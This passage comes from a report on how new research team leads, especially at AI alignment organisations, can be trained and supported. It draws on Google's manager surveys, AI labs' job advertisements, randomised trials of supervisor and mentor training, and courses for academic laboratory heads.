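points the next time. With a correlation of 0.7, that is about 4 points. The bottom quarter gained only 2 points more than everybody else, so luck could account for the whole of its extra improvement.

Regression to the mean could explain the rise only if Google followed the same managers. If it compared whoever was in the bottom quarter in 2010 with whoever was there in 2012, departures might explain the rise instead, since some of the worst managers may have left or stopped managing. The published accounts don't make clear which comparison Google used. But Bock's 75% figure is for particular managers whom Google had identified as its worst, so regression to the mean fully applies to it.

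Employees may also have changed how they answered, because Google had told them which eight things a good manager does. Some of these are easy to do visibly. Garvin argues that managers can't fake the behaviours because the questions are about actions, but Davis could have raised her score by scheduling a weekly meeting, even if it didn't help the person who attended.

A more worrying possibility is that managers get good scores by avoiding hard conversations. Chris Loux, who ran a renewals team, suspected this of colleagues with scores of 95%. Google checked whether employees punished managers for bad reviews, and found that changes in employees' performance ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in their managers' scores. This is reassuring about formal reviews, but a manager could still get good scores by never telling anybody that their work is weak. Kuhn described this failure,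 and it is probably the more likely one in a new lead.

Even if the managers did improve, we can't tell from the scores which part of the programme helped. Bock's claim about the worst managers dates from early 2011, when the first survey was about seven months old, so the courses that Google introduced that year can hardly be the reason. He later claimed, in Quartz's *Google is tackling the science of how to build excellent teams*, that survey feedback helps managers improve without much training. If he is right, that is good news for small organisations, which can afford a questionnaire more easily than training courses.

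Garvin acknowledges that nobody knows how much an improvement in scores affects sales, productivity or profit. He also worries that employees will tire of the surveys. His examples come mostly from managers who were happy with the programme, including two winners of Google's award, so he provides little evidence about managers whom the reports discouraged.

Google's survey would also be less useful to a small alignment team, because Google shows a manager results only when at least three people have answered. If a lead had four reports and two forgot the survey, the lead would see no results, and one person changing their mind on a question would move its score by 25 points. It is also hard to keep answers anonymous among four people who know one another's opinions. The lead's own manager could get most of the benefit by asking each of the lead's reports the same questions in person twice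 a year and telling the lead about anything that came up more than once.

### What Google does now

Google now sums up a manager's job as delivering results, developing people and building community. It asks managers to set goals in these areas each January, gives them feedback from their own managers every quarter, and collects ratings from their teams once a year.

The biggest change since Project Oxygen is that the duties now affect pay and promotion. In 2010 Google kept the surveys separate from performance reviews because it thought employees would otherwise resent the programme as imposed from above. Tying the duties to pay and promotion gives managers a reason to take them seriously, but also a reason to avoid unpopular decisions, such as ending a project that somebody loves. It may also make kind employees answer the surveys more generously.

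According to Google's *Building manager capability at scale* (2025), new managers begin with an onboarding programme and basic training. They can then get one-to-one coaching or join a group of other managers to discuss common problems. Human resources also sends them material when they are likely to need it, for example before they give someone bad news in an annual review. That timing seems sensible, since advice about a conversation is easier to use the day before than six months earlier.

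In October 2025 Google opened one of its courses to the public. *Amplify your leadership skills with Google People Management Essentials* (Glaser, 2025) describes it as a course for new and aspiring managers, so a lead at a nonprofit with no training budget could try it. But it can hardly include ratings from the lead's own team, which may have mattered most at Google.

### What the AI labs offer

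A researcher about to lead a team at an AI lab would want to know whether she will get a management course, whether the lab has its own coaches, and whether someone else will handle people management. She would also want to know whether she can try the job for a fixed period and return to research if it doesn't work out.

In the table, "stated" means the organisation has described the item publicly. "Inferred" means it probably follows from something the organisation has said about a wider programme. "Not public" means job advertisements, official web pages and interviews with staff don't appear to mention it, though it may well exist.

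| | Courses for new managers | Coaches on staff | Separate people manager | Trial period as a manager | Way back to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stated, but still in development in 2026 | Not public | Stated | Not public | Inferred |
| Google DeepMind | Inferred | Inferred | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
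| UK AI Security Institute | Not public | Not public | Stated | Not public | Not public |

**Anthropic** has published the most about its manager training, nearly all of it in job advertisements. Its advertisement for a *Lead, Talent Development & Enablement*, online in May 2026, was for one of the first specialists on a new team that will train staff, mainly managers. The programmes will cover first-time managers, among other groups, through workshops, online sessions and self-study material. The advertisement shows that Anthropic plans to build this training, but not what a researcher who became a lead last year received beyond the talk Kuhn gave to managers there.

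The older interpretability advertisement does mention a work trial, but this is a hiring step that helps set a candidate's pay, not a chance to try the job and step back. The advertisement also lists an education stipend as a benefit, which might pay for an outside course.

There is little evidence that leads can return to research after moving into management. Anthropic has advertised a job building an internal transfer programme and advising employees who want to move. A lead who missed research could presumably use the programme to apply for a research post, but that is much weaker than a promise, made before she takes the team, that she can have her old job back.

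**Google DeepMind** is part of Google, and Google says its programmes are for all its managers, so a new lead at DeepMind can probably use the onboarding, training and coaches. Google's pages don't describe what DeepMind's managers do in practice. Nanda probably took over his team there before much training could have helped.

**OpenAI** brings in an executive coach, Joe Hudson, but there is no public sign that he coaches new research leads. A company of its size very likely has some manager training, so the row of "not public" entries mostly reflects how little the company discloses.

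The UK AI Security Institute advertised for an experienced line manager for its alignment team. Hiring one reduces the need to train a beginner but doesn't help a researcher on the team who wants to learn to manage.

The two blank columns matter more than the missing courses, at least for researchers who are unsure about managing. Kuhn needed three attempts before he stayed a manager, and he could make them because he could return to engineering in between. A lab could offer the same option by agreeing in writing that a new lead may return to her previous post and pay after six months, without it counting against her. The disruption would fall mainly on the team, which might have three leads in a year. Naming a caretaker at the start, perhaps the lead's own manager, would help.

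### A technical lead and a people manager

Anthropic has split the job of leading its interpretability team between two people, and the newer advertisement names Chris Olah as research lead. By default, the manager is responsible for people and projects, while the technical lead is responsible for research and engineering. In *Team Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic says it has seen other ways of dividing the work succeed, but doesn't describe them.

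Suppose such a team has a technical lead, Priya, and a manager, Martin. One of their researchers, Omar, has spent three months on a method for tracing how a model does arithmetic, and it works only on very small models. Priya decides whether to continue the work, and she stops it because she thinks the method's failure on larger models is fundamental. Martin rates Omar's performance for those three months, which affects Omar's pay.

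Martin can't make his decision well without Priya. Omar deserves a good rating if he ran careful experiments on an idea that happened to be wrong, but he may not if he ignored an early sign that the method was failing. Only somebody who understands the experiments can tell which happened. Priya also has to consult Martin, who may know that this is the second project Omar has lost this year and that he is thinking of leaving.

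The advantage is that each of them only has to be good at half the job. A researcher with excellent judgment can set a direction without first learning to run a performance review, and the lab doesn't have to promote her into work she does badly. She also keeps time for research. Omar can confide in someone who didn't choose his project.

But Omar now answers to two people, who may disagree about his priorities. Priya also still needs some management skills, because she has to tell Omar that his project is over, which is as hard as any conversation Martin will have with him. If she assumes that Martin will handle all the awkward conversations, Omar may hear the news second-hand.

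The division of work between manager and research lead has probably changed. In the older advertisement, Anthropic said the manager would not be the main person setting direction, and treated a year of technical experience as a bonus. In the newer one, it wants somebody who has led highly technical teams, can contribute to technical discussions and will work with the research lead on direction. For another group, in *Team Manager, Alignment RL*, it looked for five or more years in software engineering and wanted the manager to develop the team's roadmap with the research lead. Perhaps managers who couldn't follow the work found it hard to judge the people doing it, or perhaps better candidates had become available.

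#### How big a team needs two people

The second salary is the clearest cost. Suppose a people manager costs as much as one researcher, and a good one raises the rest of the team's output by 14%, the gap between the strong and the weak boss in the study by Lazear and colleagues. The manager is then worth the salary in a team of eight or more researchers, because 14% of eight researchers' output is just over one researcher's output.

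The technical lead's time also counts. If the manager takes over two days a week of her work, the team gets back 0.4 of a researcher, and a team of $N$ researchers breaks even when

$$0.14N + 0.4 \geq 1$$

That brings the minimum team size down to five. But 14% is a high estimate because it assumes the technical lead would have been a weak manager. If the gain is 5%, roughly the effect of a boss one standard deviation better than average, the team needs 12 people. These numbers come from a different kind of work, so they are only a rough guide, but they fit Anthropic's preference for splitting the job in larger teams.

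A nonprofit with a team of four probably can't justify a full-time people manager. It could share one between two or three teams, or ask its research director to take on some of the reviews and hiring while a new lead learns. The second option costs no extra salary, but the research director is probably already short of time.

### No lab has published an evaluation

None of the four organisations appears to have published an evaluation of its manager training, or a comparison of teams with one leader and teams with two. Their job advertisements, web pages about management and staff interviews describe programmes and intentions. Google's survey scores come closest to measuring results, but they cover the whole company and don't show research teams separately. Google also reports that employees whose managers do well on the three duties feel more productive, but this is a correlation between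 two sets of opinions.

Anthropic may be the first to do better. In another 2026 job advertisement, for a *People Research Scientist*, the company seeks someone to study which manager behaviours affect teams and to measure whether its programmes for managers work. It asks for skill in designing experiments and studies that follow groups of employees over time.

That will be difficult if the training keeps changing, and the advertisement for the training specialist calls for first versions within days or weeks. But a quick first version is a good opportunity for a trial. It will probably have too few places for everyone, so Anthropic could assign them by lottery and, six months later, compare how teams rate the managers who got a place and those who didn't. By the earlier calculation, the trial would need about 128 new managers to detect an effect of 0.5. No alignment team will have that many,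 but a fast-growing company might appoint them across all its departments within a year or two.

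## Field experiments that trained managers

No AI lab has published a trial of its manager training, but economists have tested similar training in other industries. The most informative trial took place in Indian garment factories, where the employer already recorded each production line's hourly output, so the researchers could measure the training's effect without relying on anyone's opinion of it.

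### An hour a week for garment supervisors

Shahi Exports makes clothes for international brands in roughly 70 factories. Supervisors on its sewing lines assign workers to machines, move them when a bottleneck forms, and cover for absences. In an earlier paper, *Managerial Quality and Productivity Dynamics*, Adhvaryu and Nyshadham used two years of daily output records from a large Indian garment firm to find out what the best supervisors did differently. These supervisors focused closely on managing their workers, acted without waiting for their own managers, and believed they could influence what happened on the line.

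Adhvaryu, Murathanoglu and Nyshadham (2023), in *On the Allocation and Impacts of Managerial Training*, tested a course built around those habits. The course had 25 weekly one-hour sessions in four modules. Supervisors practised giving and asking for feedback in role plays, used case studies to trace a problem to its cause, and planned how a team would fill an imaginary order. Other sessions covered stress, motivating workers and preventing harassment.

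The firm listed 1,849 eligible supervisors, and the researchers randomly assigned 928 to the course and 921 to a comparison group. They could link 954 of the supervisors to 561 production lines. Many lines had more than one supervisor, so the researchers compared lines by the share of their supervisors who were assigned to the course.

The researchers measured output as the number of garments a line made in a day, as a percentage of its target. During the course, which averaged about nine months, lines whose supervisors all had places on it made 4.1 percentage points more of their target than lines where no supervisor did, a gain of 7.3%. A line that would have made 560 shirts against a target of 1,000 made about 600. The gain peaked about four months after the course began, and was 3.3 points, or 5.8%, over the six months after it ended. The researchers think it shrank partly because supervisors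 left or moved to other lines, though some may have forgotten what they learned.

The researchers estimate that the course earned the firm about $4.5 million after costs, or 54 times what it cost. Much of that return comes from the size of the teams. The researchers matched about 55,000 workers to the lines they studied, or nearly 100 for each line over the period. For an alignment lead with four reports, a 7% gain would be worth a bit more than a quarter of one researcher's work. That would still be a large return on 25 hours of the lead's time.

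Two of the three authors are unpaid executives of Good Business Lab, a nonprofit that does related research, and the team designed the course it evaluated. They didn't publish a plan for their analysis in advance, and the 2023 working paper had not been through peer review. But the firm collected the output figures for its own purposes, and the result holds when the researchers include the lines they had dropped for unreliable records.

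### Whom the managers wanted to train

Shahi can't train everyone at once, so it usually asks middle managers, who work with the supervisors every day, to nominate supervisors for training. Before the lottery, the researchers asked these managers to rank their supervisors by who would benefit most, and told them that a high ranking would improve a supervisor's chance of a place. The researchers then drew lots separately among supervisors with high, moderate and low rankings, so each group included some who got a place and some who didn't.

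Output rose much more on lines whose supervisors the managers had ranked low. It rose by 6.2 points during the course and 6.6 afterwards, or about 12% more than those lines would otherwise have made. On lines with highly ranked supervisors, output rose by 1.5 points during the course, which could easily be chance, and the gain afterwards was about zero.

The managers did know who needed help. In the same survey, they had scored each supervisor's skills from 1 to 5, and supervisors with low scores for management skills gained most. The researchers estimate that the course raised output during training by about 6 points for supervisors who scored 3, about 2 points for those who scored 4, and not at all for those who scored 5. Regression to the mean may explain the gains of Google's weakest managers, but it can't explain this result, because low scorers who didn't get a place on the course would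 have recovered too.

The researchers used a statistical model to estimate what would happen if the firm had training places for half the lines and filled those places in different ways.

| How the firm fills the places | Average gain in output (percentage points of target) |
|---|---|
| Middle managers' recommendations | About 0 |
| Lottery | 2.8 |
| Lowest scores for organising the line | 4.9 |
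| Lowest scores for management skills | 5.2 |

The firm often tests new programmes on people its middle managers nominate. If it had done that here, it would probably have concluded that the course didn't work and cancelled it.

Adhvaryu and colleagues think the managers chose so badly because they were trying to keep supervisors who might leave. When a supervisor quits, a middle manager often has to cover the job and train the replacement. Supervisors with a place on the course were 15% less likely to quit. The reduction was 22% among highly ranked supervisors and 3% among low-ranked ones. All 50 managers in a later survey said they would use benefits such as training to keep talented supervisors.

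This explanation is plausible but much less certain than the result. The sample was too small to show that the effect on quitting differed between the two groups. Highly ranked supervisors without a place in the training quit somewhat more often than low-ranked ones, but a difference that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. The managers may also have understood the question differently, because it asked who would gain the most from the training and didn't mention output. They tended to recommend people with more experience and people they thought were motivated to improve, which makes sense if they took "gain" to mean "appreciate".

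A research director could easily make the same choice. Suppose she can send one of her two team leads on a course. Hana runs her team well, is eager to learn, and has an offer from another lab. Joel's team members often don't know what he wants from them. The director may want to send Hana, as a reward or to persuade her to stay, but the factory result suggests that Joel's team would gain more.

Sending Hana isn't necessarily a mistake, though. The factory managers' choices would have been justified only if losing a supervisor cost the firm between $31,000 and $62,000, or 11 to 23 times a supervisor's yearly earnings. An alignment organisation has more to lose when a lead leaves, because replacements are scarce, and less to gain in output, because its teams are small. If the aim is to keep Hana, the director should judge the course by whether she stays, not by whether her team improves.

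To find who would gain most in output, she could score each lead on specific skills, such as giving clear instructions or dealing with weak work, and start with the lowest scorers. The managers at Shahi gave their scores before anybody mentioned the course. The researchers warn that managers would adjust their scores once they knew the scores decided who got a place. Training every new lead would be simpler at a small organisation.

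### Training leaders in Turkish head offices

Office work is closer to research than sewing is. In *Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations*, Alan, Corekcioglu and Sutter (2023) studied more than 3,000 head-office employees at 20 large companies in Turkey. Their programme encouraged people to help one another and use professional language, and focused on how leaders treat their subordinates. The researchers randomized whole companies, which makes sense for a programme meant to change the atmosphere of an office, because participants would otherwise have worked beside people who weren't taking part.

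Leaders at the companies that got the programme were less likely to leave, and fewer employees there lacked professional support. In an earlier version of the paper, Alan and colleagues also reported less toxic competition, more willingness to return favours, and higher satisfaction. Relationships between leaders and subordinates improved in particular, according to *Article by Matthias Sutter and his co-authors is forthcoming* (2022), a notice from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods.

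The trial is smaller than 3,000 people makes it sound, because colleagues share the same bosses and the same good and bad years. If each company contributes $m$ people, and a fraction $\rho$ of the variation in their answers is between companies, the number of people is worth only

$$\frac{\text{number of people}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With 150 people per company and a $\rho$ of 0.05, which is a guess, 3,000 people are worth about 355. That is still a respectable number, but an unusual year at two or three companies could change the result.

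Both trials suggest that training leaders makes them more likely to stay, but there is less evidence that it makes their teams more likely to stay. The garment researchers found no change in worker turnover, although they had trouble matching workers to lines. Hoffman and Tadelis found that employees of better people managers were much less likely to leave, so a course might need to produce large or longer-lasting improvements in managers before their teams stay too.

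### What the wider research adds

Two trials can't show which parts of a course matter. Lacerenza, Reyes and colleagues (2017), in *Leadership training design, delivery, and implementation*, combined 335 employee samples from decades of leadership training research and sorted the outcomes into four kinds.

| Outcome | What it measures | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | What people thought of the course | 0.63 |
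| Learning | What they knew or could do afterwards | 0.73 |
| Transfer | What they did differently at work | 0.82 |
| Results | What changed for their team or organisation | 0.72 |

Lacerenza and colleagues conclude that leadership training is substantially more effective than people had thought. The effects they report are larger than the averages from the coaching trials, but most of the underlying studies are weaker. They label 208 of the 335 samples in their supplement as comparing the same people before and after training, with no separate comparison group. Another 62 compared separate groups, 58 did both, and seven have no label.

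The supplement doesn't record which studies assigned people at random, so the number of randomised trials is unknown. It is at most 127, the number of samples that had or might have had a comparison group, and is probably much lower. The 208 before-and-after samples can't separate the effect of a course from ordinary learning on the job.

The adjustment puts both kinds of study on the same scale, but it doesn't remove the improvement in before-and-after studies that would have happened without training. The list of factors that might change the effect also omits study design, which four of the five earlier meta-analyses in the supplement took into account, so it is hard to tell how much of the larger effect comes from including weaker studies.

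Some of the individual results are also too large to take literally. One sample of 328 people has an effect size of 8.09. A change that large in men's height would make the average man more than half a metre taller. Effect sizes like this can arise when everybody starts with nearly the same score, because a small spread in scores inflates the effect size.

The analysis is more useful as a guide to designing courses. Effects were larger when organisers did a needs analysis, which QIC-WD's *Leadership Training*, a research summary, describes as systematically finding out what training people need and designing the course around it. Effects were also larger when people got feedback, when courses combined several teaching methods, especially practice, and when organisers spread out the sessions. Training at the workplace, with a teacher in the room, did better than self-administered courses.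 But none of these comparisons came from assigning people to different versions of the same course. Organisers who do a needs analysis may also hire better teachers, for example, and the teachers might be the real cause of the larger effects.

The garment course had nearly all of these features, and its places were assigned by lottery. Its results make it more likely that the features work in combination, but don't show which ones a course could leave out.

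Newer reviews don't change this picture much. *The Effectiveness of Management Training Programs* (2023), published by the Inter-American Development Bank, combines 44 studies of 68 programmes and finds gains in productivity, profits and firm survival. It aimed to guide policy on entrepreneurship and firm growth, so it is more relevant to running a business than to leading a team inside one. *Leadership training in healthcare*, a review of existing reviews, found better outcomes when courses were tailored to participants' needs, but most of the evaluations relied on self-report and few looked at results for the organisation.

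Kingsley-Smith, Farrier and colleagues, in *Leadership development programmes in healthcare research*, reviewed courses for researchers. Courses taught entirely by outsiders were less likely to show benefits for the organisation than courses taught by insiders or a mix of both, though the authors say this needs more study. An AI lab could act on this finding cheaply by asking an experienced lead to teach some sessions.

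### What a course for research leads could copy

A course for new alignment leads could copy the garment training's timetable of one hour a week for about six months. That adds up to roughly three working days. By the earlier estimate of what a team of four loses while its lead is learning, the course would make up for the lead's time even if it made her effective only two working days sooner. Weekly sessions also let people try things out between classes. A lead could practise telling a colleague that an analysis isn't good enough, have the real conversation that week, and come back to discuss how it went.

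The content of the training is harder to copy. Adhvaryu and Nyshadham knew which habits mattered because they had already compared supervisors' habits with their lines' output. Nobody has done this for alignment leads. The closest substitute would be to ask leads' direct reports and line managers what new leads most often get wrong. Their answers would probably cover feedback and planning well but miss mistakes in choosing research questions, because a bad question can look promising for months.

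The supervisors in the garment trial had held the role for about five years on average, so the trial doesn't show what the course would do for someone in their first month. New leads might gain more because they have more to learn, or less because they would soon pick up some of the material on the job.

Training the people a lead manages may also help. Stanton (2026), in *Why employee training pays companies twice*, describes a 16-week course for frontline staff at a Colombian government agency. Participants completed 10% more work in the following 12 weeks than in the same period a year earlier. They also sent their managers fewer emails asking for help, which left the managers more time for their own work. This is a summary in an opinion piece, and other things may have changed at the agency during that year. But if a lead spends her mornings fixing a junior researcher's code, sending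 him on a coding course might help her more than taking a management course herself.

### Why the result is hard to check in research

The garment researchers analysed about 228,000 daily records from 480 lines. An alignment organisation could only count papers. If they arrive independently, the formula for sizing a coaching trial gives the number needed to detect a 7.3% gain:

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{0.073^2} \approx 2{,}900 \text{ papers in each group}$$

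A team that finishes four papers a year would finish five in 15 months, the time from the start of the garment course to the end of its follow-up. The trial would therefore need nearly 600 teams in each group, far more than the field has.

An organisation would have to rely on easier measures, and the garment trial shows how those can mislead. The researchers tested supervisors on the material before and after each module, and scores rose 22 to 39 percentage points more for those on the course than for the comparison group. Highly ranked supervisors learned about as much as low-ranked ones, and the course seemed to make them more likely to stay, but it did not raise their lines' output. Without the output records, anyone comparing the two groups would have picked the highly ranked supervisors as the better people to train.

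A lab that judges its manager training by quizzes and retention could make the same mistake. Asking a lead's direct reports, especially about specific events, would probably get closer to what the output records showed. For example, the lab could ask whether the lead has told them in the past month that something they were doing wasn't worth finishing.

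## Courses for new heads of academic laboratories

Universities have been putting researchers in charge of teams for much longer than AI labs have. A biologist who wins a grant or a faculty post after years at the bench soon has to hire people, judge their work and decide what they study. This is the closest precedent for a researcher becoming an alignment lead, and scientific societies and universities have had time to build courses for new lab heads.

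### How laboratory heads and their staff see management

In 2018 the journal Nature surveyed 3,200 scientists, including 655 laboratory heads, about life in their laboratories. According to Everett, in *Values-Based Leadership*, 90% of these heads said they kept up with their group's experiments and consistently reviewed the work. One in five junior scientists, however, described their laboratory in words like "tense" or "toxic". More than 40% of respondents who didn't run a laboratory thought theirs could do better science if its head had more training in mentoring and management. Monya Baker, a senior editor at Nature, told Partan (2018), in *Study*, that heads consistently saw things as "much rosier" than their students and postdocs did.

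The heads and the junior staff didn't necessarily come from the same laboratories, so part of the gap may reflect who replied. For example, heads who neglect their groups may be less likely to answer the survey.

Baker's most useful finding for a new lead is that laboratory heads looked at raw data less often than they should, and that their staff would welcome them looking more often. A lead who fears micromanaging, as Kuhn did, could start by asking to see the data behind a result.

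Two thirds of the heads had received no training in managing people or running a laboratory. Everett limits this to "within the past year", which Partan leaves out, so some may have had training earlier. Among those who had been trained, five in six found it useful.

A later survey by Wellcome, a British research charity, found a similar mismatch. In *What researchers think about the culture they work in*, 80% of researchers who managed people said they had the knowledge and skills to manage a diverse team, but only 48% had received training. Only 55% of the people they managed had received feedback on their performance in the past year. According to the National Academies' *On Leading a Lab* (2024), a speaker at a US workshop in December 2023 said that 61% of researchers had felt pressure from a supervisor to produce a particular result. That misquotes the survey, in which 61% had witnessed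 bullying or harassment and 23% of junior researchers and students had felt such pressure. Even 23% is high enough to worry a lead who badly wants an experiment to work.

Little seems to have changed since. *Launching an independent research laboratory in a digital era* (April 2026) argues that many new heads still learn to lead and manage largely through experience.

### Four days near Heidelberg

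The European Molecular Biology Organisation (EMBO) began the best-known course for new laboratory heads more than 20 years ago. EMBO's *Laboratory Leadership for Group Leaders (and equivalent)* gives an almost hour-by-hour schedule for the four-day course. Two trainers work from flipcharts, and participants supply most of the examples. EMBO ran a three-day version with 20 participants near Bergen in April 2026, according to TMF (2026), a Norwegian research foundation.

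EMBO's *Registration* listed the in-person course at €2,990 in early 2025, including a room and meals but not travel. The three-day online course cost €1,990 before tax. The table gives the total planned time for each subject, but the trainers adjust these times to suit the group.

| Subject | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| One's own role, personality and emotions | 7 h 40 min | 6 h 10 min |
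| Feedback, difficult conversations and conflict | 5 h | 5 h |
| Team dynamics, values and motivation | 4 h 35 min | 4 h 35 min |
| Coaching people to solve their own problems | 3 h 45 min | 45 min |
| Hiring interviews | 1 h 30 min | None |
| Delegation | 45 min | 45 min |
| Welcome and closing | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 45 min |

Suppose Ruth, the lead who spends her mornings fixing one report's code, attends in person. On the second day she prepares and practises giving a piece of feedback that matters to her. On the third, the group works through a participant's real conflict, and she can offer one of her own. A session on the last day, called "Who's got the monkey?", covers problems that team members try to hand to their manager. She learns there to help her report solve a simple problem himself, which she has failed to do with the code. She also learns to ask every job candidate the same questions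 in the same way, so that she can compare their answers.

The largest block of the course is about helping participants understand themselves. It includes almost two and a half hours on personality models, more than three times as long as the course spends on delegation. One of these models is the Enneagram, which sorts people into nine types and has mixed scientific support. Some people probably learn something about themselves this way, but a lead who can spare only one day would do better to practise feedback.

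EMBO restricts the four-day course to people who already run a group or have secured a post running one, because participants learn a lot from others at the same stage (*Frequently Asked Questions*). Researchers who only hope to lead a group can take a three-day course for postdocs, which omits some of the sessions that depend on having staff. An alignment lead would probably qualify for the longer course, since it is open to people in equivalent jobs and TMF says the content applies in any discipline.

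In the US, the same course cost $3,000 to $3,200 in July 2024, according to ASCB, a society of cell biologists. That is about five days' pay for a researcher earning $150,000 a year. Adding the four days away from work brings the total to roughly nine researcher-days, before travel. By the earlier estimate of what a team of four loses while its lead is learning, the course would break even if it made her effective four or five working days sooner.

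#### Weekly sessions instead

A team at Washington University in St. Louis developed Compass with US government money. Like the garment course, it meets weekly. Washington University School of Medicine's *Leadership and Management Training and Mentoring for Early-Career Researchers* (2024) describes three hours a week online for ten weeks, followed by six months of lighter mentoring. The course was free at first. By September 2025 it cost faculty $2,000, while postdocs could take a six-week version free, according to Dartmouth's *Enrolling Now for Compass* (2025).

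Compass also spends more time on managing research itself, including written procedures, data handling and effective meetings. This emphasis comes from the team's research into why laboratories break the rules. James DuBois, a member of that team, runs a separate programme for researchers who kept their jobs after a violation. He told the workshop that the main cause was usually a head who was overstretched and wasn't paying enough attention. An alignment lead is more likely to publish a striking result caused by a bug than to break a safety rule, but better supervision would help prevent both.

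### A trial with 283 mentors

Pfund, House and colleagues (2014), in *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars*, ran a randomised trial of mentor training at 16 institutions in the United States and Puerto Rico. The mentors were faculty members who each supervised a trainee's research, much as a fellowship mentor does. Of the 1,261 mentors contacted, 283 joined, each with one trainee. The researchers randomly assigned 144 mentors to training and 139 to a comparison group.

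The training lasted eight hours, usually in four two-hour sessions, over an average of five weeks. Mentors discussed cases about communication, expectations, checking what a trainee understands, diversity, independence and careers. Mentors and mentees both rated the mentor's skill on 26 items, using a scale from 1 to 7, before the training and three months after it ended. At the end, they also re-rated the mentor's original skill in retrospect.

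| Measure | Training | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors' own scores, before to after | +0.40 | +0.18 | 0.22 |
| Mentors' own scores, looking back | +0.70 | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mentees' scores for their mentor, looking back | +0.35 | +0.16 | 0.19 |
| Mentors who said they had changed something | 87% | 42% | 45 points |
| Mentees who noticed at least one improvement | 68% | 57% | 11 points |
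| Mentees who noticed two or more | 44% | 24% | 20 points |

The main result, in the first row, is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Untrained mentors also raised their own scores, by almost half as much as trained mentors did, perhaps because answering 26 questions about mentoring makes people think about it.

The gap more than doubles when mentors rate their earlier selves in hindsight, because those who took the course gave themselves lower ratings. Pfund and colleagues interpret this as learning, since people may not know what they were doing badly until somebody shows them. Mentors who wanted to believe the eight-hour course had been worthwhile would also rate their earlier selves lower.

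The mentees' answers are better evidence than the mentors', because 93% of mentees didn't know whether their mentor had taken the course. Measured by the share who reported any improvement, the effect was about four times as large in the mentors' answers as in the mentees'. Bias among the mentors may not explain all of that difference. Mentors rated how they treated everyone they supervised, while each mentee could judge only one relationship, so a mentee could have missed a change the mentor made with another trainee.

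The mentees' evidence is also mixed. Their ratings of their mentors before and after the training didn't differ reliably between the two groups, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The difference in the share who noticed at least one improvement also narrowly missed significance. The abstract omits both results and reports only the favourable ones. Still, the share of mentees who noticed two or more improvements was 20 percentage points higher for trained mentors, which is hard to explain by chance or by a wish to please. Eight hours of training probably changed how some mentors behaved, though the change was barely noticeable to their mentees.

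The mentors had volunteered, and Pfund and colleagues acknowledge that less motivated people might respond differently. The mentors also had 15 years of mentoring experience on average so, as with the garment trial, the result may not apply to someone in her first months as a lead.

### What happened to people after the courses

Pfund and colleagues didn't have time to follow the trainees' grants, publications or careers. Most evaluations of courses for researchers stop at a similar point or earlier. *Building leadership capacity among junior faculty* (Fattah, Bloom and colleagues, 2023) relied on self-reports from 50 of the 76 graduates of a 12-month programme at a New York medical school. EMBO's pages about its course give no figures for graduates' staff turnover, papers or first grants. Kingsley-Smith, Short and colleagues (2022) write in *Next Generation Leaders Programme* that it is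 unclear whether leadership programmes for biomedical researchers improve results for individuals or organisations.

Some studies measure more meaningful outcomes than confidence. *The impact of a faculty development program* compares graduates of a leadership programme at an academic medical centre with colleagues who didn't take part, matched by gender, rank, department and hiring date, to see who was promoted and who left. Matching can't remove all the selection bias, because people who are ambitious or plan to stay might be more likely to sign up.

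The wider evidence on careers is inconsistent. *Strengthening the clinical academic pathway*, a review of programmes for doctors and dentists who do research, found significantly higher retention after two career development programmes, but not after a third or after two academic training programmes. One study found more promotions after a mentorship programme, while another found no increase. Many of these programmes offered much more than a management course, so the review provides little evidence on whether a few days of training in feedback and delegation would improve retention.

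Smaller follow-up studies show why graduates' satisfaction isn't enough to judge a course. *A structured curriculum supporting biomedical trainees’ transition into independent academic positions* describes a course for 30 postdocs and senior students. Two years later, 15 completed a survey, and seven of them had moved into more senior academic jobs. If none of the other 15 had, the share for the whole group would be below a quarter. The study also had no comparison group.

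The Compass team has also tried to link lab heads' behaviour to results. Its paper *Leadership, management and team practices in research labs* surveyed 570 postdocs about how their head behaved, and the answers fell into two groups, building relationships and directing research. Postdocs who gave their head higher scores also reported higher productivity and satisfaction. But each postdoc supplied both sets of answers, so the link is partly circular, as it was with Google's manager scores.

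### How a laboratory head's job differs from a team lead's

The alignment half of this comparison is more tentative than the academic half because it relies on a handful of public cases, whereas the academic half describes a long-established career.

| | Head of an academic laboratory | Alignment team lead |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Often a fixed-term start, then a decision about a permanent post | An ordinary job, or one that lasts as long as the team's funding |
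| Hiring | Largely chooses her own students and postdocs, who usually leave after a few years | Often shares the decision with a director, and hires staff who may stay |
| Team | Usually starts empty and grows with grants | May be inherited, as Nanda's was, or built quickly, as Draganov's team of eight was |
| Pace | Plans around doctorates and grants that last years | May need to change direction within months |

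A laboratory head who hires badly can often wait for the contract to end, but an alignment lead may have to deal with lasting poor performance. She therefore has more need to know how to run formal reviews and dismiss people. EMBO's programme has sessions on feedback and conflict but none on these skills, and Compass doesn't list them among its core practices. The lead's own line manager would have to teach her.

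Timing matters more for a lead who inherits a team. Sebastian Wolf took the Bergen course just before he assembled his research group, and said it came at the perfect moment. Nanda had no such period before taking over his team. A lead in his position would have difficult conversations within weeks, and a course that fills up months in advance might come too late for the first of them. A coach could help until the course starts.

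Neither course teaches how to choose research questions. That may be reasonable for laboratory heads, since many have already persuaded a panel to fund their research plan. A new alignment lead may never have had to defend a plan for a whole team, and she has to revise hers more often because the field moves faster. She could ask a few senior researchers outside her organisation to criticise the plan as a grant panel would, which would take them an afternoon.

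Contact with other new heads may be the part of these courses that transfers best to alignment. Cancer researchers who attended EMBO's 2024 workshop set up a peer-support group that was still meeting a year later, according to one member quoted by EACR, a European cancer research association. An alignment lead at a small nonprofit may be the only person there with that job. Funders could bring EMBO's trainers to a group of 20 new leads from different organisations, as TMF did in Bergen. At the list price, that would cost about €60,000, including rooms and meals. Three months later, the organisers could ask the leads' direct reports what had changed, as Pfund and colleagues asked mentees. It would be harder to keep the reports from knowing that their lead had taken the course, though, since a team of four will notice a four-day absence.
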